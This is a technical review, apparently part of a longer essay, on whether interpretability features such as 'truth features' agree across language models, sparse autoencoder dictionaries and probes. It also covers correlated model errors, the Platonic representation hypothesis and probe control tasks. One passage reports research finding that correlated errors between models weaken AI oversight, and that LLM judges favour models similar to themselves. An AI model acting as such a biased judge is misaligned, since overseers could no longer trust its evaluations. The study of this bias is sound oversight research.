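a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

Dividing by the size of each list stops one model from dominating. In a version without this step, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. Each decoder then has to reconstruct its own model's activations from the selected latents, first using that model's values for them and then, separately, each other model's values. Half of the time, a single model selects the latents, so that the finished dictionary works with only one model running.

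The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate autoencoders, so sharing reduces accuracy only slightly. When each model selected its own latents, the median correlation between models was 0.785. Separately trained autoencoders whose latents were matched afterwards reached only 0.428, even though the best-match rule gave them an advantage. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds reached only 0.77. On average, all four models chose 59 of the same 128 latents at a given point in the text.

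Ognev and colleagues also tested whether the latents meant the same thing in each model. They labeled each of 90 latents four times, each time using only one model's strongest activations, and compared the labels only afterwards. For 88 of the latents, all four labels named the same concept. Most of the 90 came from a pool chosen partly for high correlation between models, so this result does not give a success rate for the whole dictionary. In a separate automatic test, only about 11% of shared labels were clear enough to pass in a given model, which is in the same range as the rate for ordinary autoencoders.

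The latents' effects were less similar across models. When the researchers activated a latent strongly and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, the median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This understates the similarity because translations don't count as overlap. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. But two broader measures of a latent's role each had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models.

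In the steering tests, the researchers added the directions of 12 latents, one at a time, while each model continued 16 prompts. When they matched the strength of a latent's typical strong activation, the concept appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often in every model, and the text stayed about as coherent. At twice that strength, the increase was 30 to 42 points, with some loss of coherence, and at four times, the text became incoherent. Random latents had almost no effect. Latents for topics, such as rock layers, steered well, while those for specific tokens, such as the names of months, never did. So a latent can reliably detect something in all four models even when adding its direction doesn't make any of them produce it.

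Ognev and colleagues ran the test most relevant to a truth feature, a search for latents that track particular concepts. For each of 13 families of concepts from earlier research, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts and considered only latents that responded to the difference in all four models. They then read the passages that activated the best candidates most strongly. Most candidates failed. In some cases, the latents in all four networks tracked a topic that usually accompanied the concept instead of the concept itself.

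The researchers show six latents that survived, for praise, negative feeling, hedging, conditional statements, programming operations and instructions to the reader. The hedging latent responds to words such as "perhaps" and "probably". A feature like this could easily be mistaken for a truth feature in text where writers hedge false claims more than true ones.

### How much of the agreement comes from the training

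Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training SharedSAE directly rewards two of their three signs of a shared dictionary, the choice of the same latents and correlated activations. The models may therefore agree on these signs because training made their encoders and decoders agree. Training doesn't directly reward the third sign, shared meaning.

One experiment removed the requirement that each model's latents reconstruct the other models. In this smaller version of the system, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's latents reconstructed that model about as well as before. The requirement therefore accounts for some of the agreement. The models still selected latents together, which may account for some of the rest.

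They also trained dictionaries on three of the models, froze them, and attached the fourth model by training only a new encoder and decoder. The fourth model's activations had a median correlation of 0.785 with the others, the same as when the dictionaries for all four were trained together. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which is from another company.

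This is good evidence that the frozen latents are not specific to the models they were learned from. But the new encoder was trained using those latents, so it resembles a large set of linear probes whose targets came from the original models. Like any accurate probe, it shows that the new model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The weaker agreement on causal effects is another reason for this caution.

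Joint training also makes the correlations unsuitable for calculating how closely features follow their common cause. The calculation assumes that each feature's noise is independent, but joint training selects latents together and optimizes them to reconstruct one another's models, so they are likely to share errors. If three features all had correlations of 0.785 with one another, each would have a calculated loading of 0.89 on their common cause. At 0.428, the figure for separate autoencoders, the loading would be 0.65. The lower number is safer to use, although poor matching may have made it too low. A shared dictionary is therefore better for finding candidates than for measuring how well they agree.

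Finally, Ognev and colleagues tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which wasn't in its training data. The median correlation between models was 0.72, only slightly lower than before. They concluded that the shared features come from the models and not from the training text. The result rules out a dictionary that works only on the text it was trained on. But the four models had probably all been trained on Wikipedia, since developers routinely include it in the training data of language models.

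## How independent separately trained networks are

The four language models that share a dictionary in Ognev and colleagues' experiments came from different developers, but all of them could have learned the same mistake from Wikipedia. Separately trained networks have more in common than training text, and any of these shared factors can make their features agree even when the supposed referent has little to do with the agreement.

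### What networks trained apart still share

Shared training text can lead networks to track the same proxy for truth, such as how often people assert a statement. This is hard to notice because test statements often come from similar text, where the proxy and the truth are correlated.

Networks can also depend on each other through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs. The new model can pick up the older one's mistakes, including mistakes that no person ever wrote down. If the older model treated formally phrased statements as true, the new one might too, even if the two shared no human-written training text. Developers don't always disclose this dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer and found that both were wrong on about 22% of the questions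 and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Similar architectures and objectives can also produce agreement. Most language models are transformers that learned to predict the next word, so they may group inputs in the same way because the architecture makes that grouping easy or the objective rewards it. The shared feature might then track something like a word's position in the text. The effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the data, but *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how to do so by keeping the training examples and changing their labels.

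The last source of dependence is the test inputs, which are usually the same for every network. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, activations depend on the inputs as well as on the trained model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all the similarity between them. If the true statements in a test set happen to be shorter than the false ones, features that respond to length will agree with one another and look like truth features. This could happen even if the networks were trained completely differently. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since the researcher only has to write better statements.

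### Error consistency

Two accurate networks agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right, so their mistakes are a better place to look for dependence. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which is an application of the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

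Here, two classifiers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84% instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same items.

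Error consistency can distinguish the two cases in the earlier example, where two truth features either had separate routes from truth or shared a proxy. A feature is right when it is active on a true statement or inactive on a false one. In both cases, each feature is right on 82% of statements. With separate routes, the features are both right or both wrong on about 70% of statements, so κ is 0. With the shared proxy, they are both right or both wrong on 82%, and κ is 0.39.

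A positive κ doesn't always mean that two networks work the same way. Some items, such as blurred photographs, are hard for almost any observer, so errors on them will coincide. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

They compared sixteen image networks, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with people. The highest κ was 0.793, on line drawings, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with different patterns of connections. On images that gave one object the texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. So for these images, a person was a much more independent second observer than another network.

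### The effective number of observers

Suppose n networks each measure the same thing with an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of

(1 + (n − 1) r) / n

If the errors were independent, the variance would be 1/n. We can therefore ask how many independent networks would give an average as accurate as this one. The answer is the effective number of observers:

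n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Ten networks with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent networks. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. For two classifiers of equal accuracy, κ equals the correlation between their errors, so ten classifiers that are each 80% accurate, with a κ of 0.5 for every pair, would also count as about 1.8.

The formula describes an average, and unanimous agreement can be even weaker evidence than it suggests. Suppose all ten classifiers share a single answer on half of the items and answer independently on the other half, with each answer having an 80% chance of being right. The correlation between their errors is again 0.5, but all ten are wrong together on about 10% of items. If they always answered independently, that would happen on about one item in ten million.

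The effective number of observers also depends on what the features are supposed to measure. When three features had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a proxy and responded to truth only through it, the correlations that remained between them after accounting for truth averaged about 0.40. They therefore count as about 1.7 observers of truth, but as three observers of the proxy, because their errors in measuring the proxy are independent. So r has to be the correlation between the features' errors in measuring the intended quantity, and a researcher needs labels for that quantity to calculate r.

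### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from HuggingFace's leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on HuggingFace were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

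The random baseline is probably too low. It is calculated as if all wrong answers were equally likely to be chosen, but people who write multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting one, and unrelated models might choose it for unrelated reasons. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as agreeing on an error.

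A regression on the HuggingFace data is more informative because it compares pairs of models on the same questions. Two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still agree on errors about 40% of the time. Most of the agreement above chance therefore remains between models from different companies with different architectures. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

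They also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent observers. The true number of independent observers may be higher, because all the models' errors on a résumé were calculated from the same human rating. If the person misjudged a résumé, all 20 models would appear to make the same mistake.

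Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) noted in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers to the same question, and that it ignores how confident each model is. Their measure has the same form as κ, but its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Error consistency is enough for a truth feature that is simply on or off, because such a feature can be wrong in only one way.

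Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, because distillation might explain why those agree. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Preliminary tests suggested that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be different enough to make the mistakes less similar.

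Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier and examine answers, not features. Two models could reach the same wrong answer through different internal features. Still, errors in a feature that helps produce answers will tend to appear in those answers, so these results are a reason to doubt that truth features in different language models have independent errors.

The results also apply to language models that researchers use as assistants. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A researcher who uses a language model to label test statements as true or false could run into the same problem. If the model labels a myth as true, a feature that is active on the myth will count as correct.

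### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more optimistic explanation of why networks agree is that they are all learning about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They see an image and its caption as two projections of the same events. If they are right, the networks agree because of a common cause far back in the causal chain, which is where Davidson wanted it.

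"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so networks that perform more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which reduces the options further.

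For each photograph, they found the ten other photographs that produced the most similar activations in an image network, and the ten other captions most similar to its own caption in a language model. Their main measure is the fraction of these neighbours that the two lists have in common. As with Davidson's two observers, each network receives the scene in a different form.

Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The similarity score between image and text networks was higher for more skilled language models, but it only reached 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also noted that researchers often aim for humanlike performance, which could make systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

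They support the hypothesis with a proof for an idealised world. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from those that don't. Under certain conditions, such a learner represents two observations, a and b, so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity measures how much more often the observations occur together than by chance. The proof assumes that each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, and that no two events produce the same one. Images and text then have the same co-occurrence, so learners trained on either end up with the same similarities.

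In that idealised world, nobody could write a false sentence about an event that never happened, because every sentence would correspond to its own event. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose information and involve chance. They also allow "event" to mean any variable that indexes observations, so the event behind a sentence could be that someone wrote it. A network that modelled those events perfectly would represent how often people assert a statement without representing whether it was true. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect networks to track truth rather than assertion.

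*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a statistical model of reality in this sense is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

### Testing the hypothesis with more pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was too easy because it used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In such a small collection, two networks may have the same nearest neighbours only because there are no better matches. With more pictures of cars, the nearest neighbour for an image network might be a car in the same pose, while for a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

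Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two image networks, or two text networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone can't explain the drop. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement between image and text networks stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

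Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The connection with skill also weakened. When skill was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, newer language models were less similar to image networks than the original trend predicted, although the trend partly continued on two benchmarks of language prediction and common sense. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but they agree that similarity between images and text is still well below similarity within either one.

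Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for the tendency of larger networks to score higher by chance. After the correction, the increase with network size in centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole layers, largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, so they proposed the Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks converge only on local relationships. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand inputs is still coarse, so the remaining agreement is about broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the competing claims use measures of different strength and different numbers of samples and neighbours.

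For a truth feature, fine detail matters most. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Peru" share a topic and most of their words, so two networks could match on every broad category and still differ on which sentence is true. Even among language models, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on the overall pattern of distances between sentences and weaker agreement on which sentences are close neighbours.

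*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the hypothesis and recommends changing how networks learn. It proves that joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by matching pairs of observations, arrive at the same representation up to a rotation if both observations in each pair show the same scene. A small text model of this kind matched image networks better than any language model in the comparison, including some several hundred times larger. Predicting the next word doesn't involve such pairs, and the paper calls it a remarkably inefficient way to reach a shared representation.

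### Similarity between untrained networks

If networks resemble each other because they have learned about the same world, training should make them more alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 language models from 8 families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Fourteen models formed the main group, and two with about 70 billion parameters served as a check on size. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights.

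The untrained models can only have agreed because they received the same text and processed it with similar designs. So a high CKA between two language models is not evidence that they have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang also describe the similarity that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and data, but the two scores don't establish this. Training could remove most of the original similarity and replace it with a smaller amount that reflects real learning, and CKA would not distinguish this new similarity from a residue.

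Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This pattern held for the questions about misconceptions, as one would expect if the models had all learned the same myths. But Usama and Chang suggest another explanation, based on a correlation, that on hard problems the models spread their attention over the whole text instead of concentrating on particular words.

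Mathematics was the exception, with models more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they acknowledge thinking of this explanation after seeing the result.

A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct did only slightly better on other models than always guessing the more common outcome, with 66% accuracy versus 63%.

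Usama and Chang conclude that the models share the structure of their language input, not a way of reasoning about the world that language describes. Their results support this for similarity between whole layers but are weaker evidence about any single feature, since a truth feature could match across models while everything around it differed. A researcher could check by repeating the search for a matching feature in untrained networks. If the matches there are equally good, the agreement comes from the inputs or the networks' design.

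### A new seed, new data, a new architecture or a new modality

Researchers can make networks more independent in several ways, and each removes a different explanation of their agreement.

| What differs between the networks | Explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of one training run | Anything in the data, design or objective |
| Architecture | A peculiarity of one design | Shared data and a shared objective |
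| Training data | Errors found in only one collection | Widespread myths and a shared objective |
| Modality, such as images instead of text | Wording and style | Biases in what people both photograph and describe |

Changing only the random seed is the easiest way to train a second network, but it usually produces the least independence. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the errors of two image networks became less correlated as their training differed more. The differences ranged from a new random seed to a different dataset.

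New training data doesn't always add much independence, however. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) measured the fraction of variation in one network's layer that had no consistent counterpart in another network. In a late layer of VGG-16, an image network, the fraction was 19.6% when the networks differed in their random starting weights and 19.8% when they differed in their training data. In the last such layer of ResNet-34, a deeper network, it was 78% with different starting weights and 28% with different training data. The paper attributes the instability of deeper networks to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of a small training set.

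Changing the architecture seems to help less than one might hope, given the κ of 0.793 between two very different image networks and the 40% agreement on errors between unrelated language models. Changing the modality removes more of the shared causes but also makes matching features harder to find. An image network may have a counterpart to a language model's dog feature, but a photograph can't show that a sum is correct or that a claim about the brain is a myth.

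The best change is therefore one that affects the suspected proxy. Researchers who suspect that truth features track assertion could train two small models on sets of texts that differ in which statements people repeat, so that a myth common in one set is rare in the other. Features that track assertion would then respond differently to the myth in the two models, while features that track truth would be inactive on it in both.

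## Comparing several dictionaries and probes on one network

Training two language models on deliberately different texts takes a lot of computing. Repeating the search for a feature inside one network, with a new dictionary or another kind of probe, takes much less. The two methods rule out different explanations. A truth latent that appears in only one of ten dictionaries may result from that dictionary's random starting weights, and a direction that only one kind of probe finds may reflect the probe's design. But all the dictionaries and probes use the same activations, so if the network itself responds to a proxy for truth, they may all find the proxy.

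### When two dictionaries contain the same latent

When two dictionaries describe the same layer of one network, the 212th number in every decoder direction refers to the same neuron, so the angle between two directions is meaningful, as it isn't between networks. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The smallest GPT-2 model has layers of 768 neurons. At that size, even the closest of 16,384 random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with a given direction. Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, but it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so two matching latents may still respond differently to many inputs.

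The order of the latents is still arbitrary, so a researcher has to search the second dictionary for each latent's counterpart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one assignment, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They called a latent shared if both assignments gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

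Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. All nine autoencoders received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights could explain the differences.

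Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description predicted its activity well. Its assigned counterpart in the second dictionary was active on single characters inside longer words. So even if one dictionary has no truth latent, another may have one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

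Dictionaries can also agree because they share a seed and so start from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Another group had found that latents from adjacent layers in that collection matched well, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

### Reappearance across 96 dictionaries

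Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated a latent's reappearance probability as

p = (number of other dictionaries with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Of the latents, 52% counted as stable (p of at least 0.95) and 9.8% as unstable (p of at most 0.05). After ten times as much training, about 8% were still unstable.

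One experiment tested how much the stable and unstable latents mattered by removing latents from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. It removed four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

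The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. So unstable latents tend to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, although many stable latents respond to single words.

Dictionaries can divide the same set of directions in different ways, so a latent that doesn't reappear in another dictionary isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular latents, and another has a latent that points equally between them. Its cosine with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so none of them counts as a match, even though a sum of the three reproduces it exactly.

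Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the dimensions that best described them in one dictionary also described them well in the others. An artificial test with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space produced the same pattern. The 20 features that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, whereas the other 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary. The test shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model. Before dismissing a truth latent that doesn't reappear, a researcher should therefore check whether a few latents in the other dictionary together reproduce its direction.

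Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The GPT-2 figures come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents active (here, 64). Gerasimov and colleagues also trained the older type, which encourages sparsity with a penalty in the loss. At nearly the same sparsity, 81% of its latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Both types were trained on the same network, so a latent's high reappearance probability partly reflects the choice of autoencoder.

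### More data and stricter matches

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. The paper compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens and closer still with 25 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while few of its latents meet that standard.

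The figures were much higher on a weaker measure, the share of latents that the encoder and decoder assignments matched to the same counterpart. This share was 67% with 5 million tokens, but most of the matched pairs had cosines below 0.7. In one moderately similar pair from another dictionary, the first latent was active on medical words and the second on mathematical expressions and code.

The shared starting weights may explain some of this weaker agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index number in their respective dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights.

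They also prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same directions as both amounts grow, provided that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one such dictionary exists. The second condition may fail when several sets of latents describe the same plane equally well, and then more data would not be enough to make the dictionaries converge.

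The results of these studies are hard to compare because almost everything about them differs.

| Network | Latents | What differed between dictionaries | Directions that had to match | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Starting weights | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 33,000 | Starting weights | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,000 | Starting weights | Decoder only | 75% on average |
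| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 50 million or 500 million tokens | Encoder and decoder | 29% |

The method of assigning partners probably matters least. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they replaced their best-match rule with a one-to-one assignment. Dictionary size matters more, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for the same model had fewer latents in common.

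How similar two dictionaries appear also depends on the statistic used to compare them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share that meet the strict standard. Suppose half of the latents in a dictionary have a best cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The average is then 0.80, the share above 0.7 is 50%, and the share that meet the strict standard may be lower still.

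### Plausible labels in a random network

Researchers often treat a language model's ability to describe a latent as a second sign that the latent is meaningful. The language model reads passages that activate the latent and proposes a description, which is then tested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a test in which the language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether those tokens activate the latent.

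They applied this test to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. At the largest size, descriptions of latents from the random copy scored about as well as those from the trained model. At the smallest sizes, descriptions from the random copies scored lower. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

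Descriptions of latents in a random network can be correct. Random weights still preserve information about the current token, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is active only on "perhaps", which "the word *perhaps*" describes correctly. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A good description therefore shows that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it during training.

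Whether latents reappear across dictionaries distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than the scores of automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score well. So a stable latent probably reflects something the network learned.

Even when a latent recurs, it may be unclear what it tracks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives an example from an image network, in which two different latents were active on the same patch of an animal's head and both recurred across independent runs. They could be tracking different properties of the patch, but their stability does not show which property each one tracks. Similarly, if GPT-2 had learned how often people assert each statement, a latent that tracks this frequency could reappear in all 96 dictionaries.

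### Control tasks

Another check is to use a different kind of probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that use only a few SAE latents, probes that measure how similar an input's activations are to each class's average, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

A flexible probe may itself compute much of the property it is meant to detect in the network. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

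Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network represents or what the probe itself has memorised. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

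| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

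Critics soon pointed out weaknesses in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and looks little like real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model scored 74% on the control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which also reflects how hard they are to extract.

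Hewitt and Liang's test detects memorisation but not proxies, since a highly selective truth probe could still be tracking how often people assert a statement. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the test to check for one suspected proxy. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that used only the position would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real ones.

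The same method would work for testing whether a probe tracks truth. A researcher could sort statements into narrow bands by how often people assert them, then shuffle the true and false labels within each band. A probe that tracked only how often people assert a statement would predict the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones, so its selectivity would be near zero.

Ivanova and colleagues also recommend predicting the activations from the properties, the reverse of what a probe does. If truth and assertion were equally easy to read from a layer, but assertion explained more of the variation in the layer's activations, the layer would probably be closer to representing assertion. The descriptions of the two properties should be about equally detailed, because a more detailed description tends to fit the activations better regardless of what the network represents.

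### Directions, predictions and errors

Two probes can have similar directions, make similar predictions or make the same mistakes. A researcher needs to check these separately, because probes can agree closely in one way and differ in another.

Let w and v be the directions of two linear probes, and let Σ be the table of covariances between the network's neurons. Before the function σ turns them into probabilities, the probes' readings have the correlation

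r = wᵀΣv / √[(wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv)]

This equals the cosine between w and v if all the neurons vary equally and independently, but real neurons don't. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A probe that reads only the first has the direction (1, 0), and one that reads only the second has (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, even though the two probes always give the same reading.

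Conversely, two probes can have similar directions but weakly correlated readings. Suppose two neurons vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 100. Probes with directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but the second neuron dominates the second probe's reading, so the correlation between the two readings is only 0.10. The same could happen with a pair of dictionary latents, so comparing their activations is a useful check on matches made by cosine.

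As with two networks, the errors of two accurate probes are more informative than their overall agreement. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels looked wrong, so they made a corrected set from the majority vote of three language models. Measured against the corrected labels, a linear probe, a probe on 128 latents and a single latent had about the same accuracy.

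On the sentences whose original labels were wrong, the single latent did best and the linear probe did worst. Since their overall accuracy was about equal, the single latent must have made more mistakes than the linear probe on the other sentences. The linear probe may have learned some of the errors in its training labels. The three language models may make the same mistakes as each other, so the corrected labels aren't certain.

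### SAE latents against linear probes

That example was part of a larger comparison in which Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 sets of labelled text, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each set, they trained an SAE probe on only the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard kinds of probe that read the activations directly. When they used separate validation data to choose the best method for each set, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 sets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce or labels were noisy.

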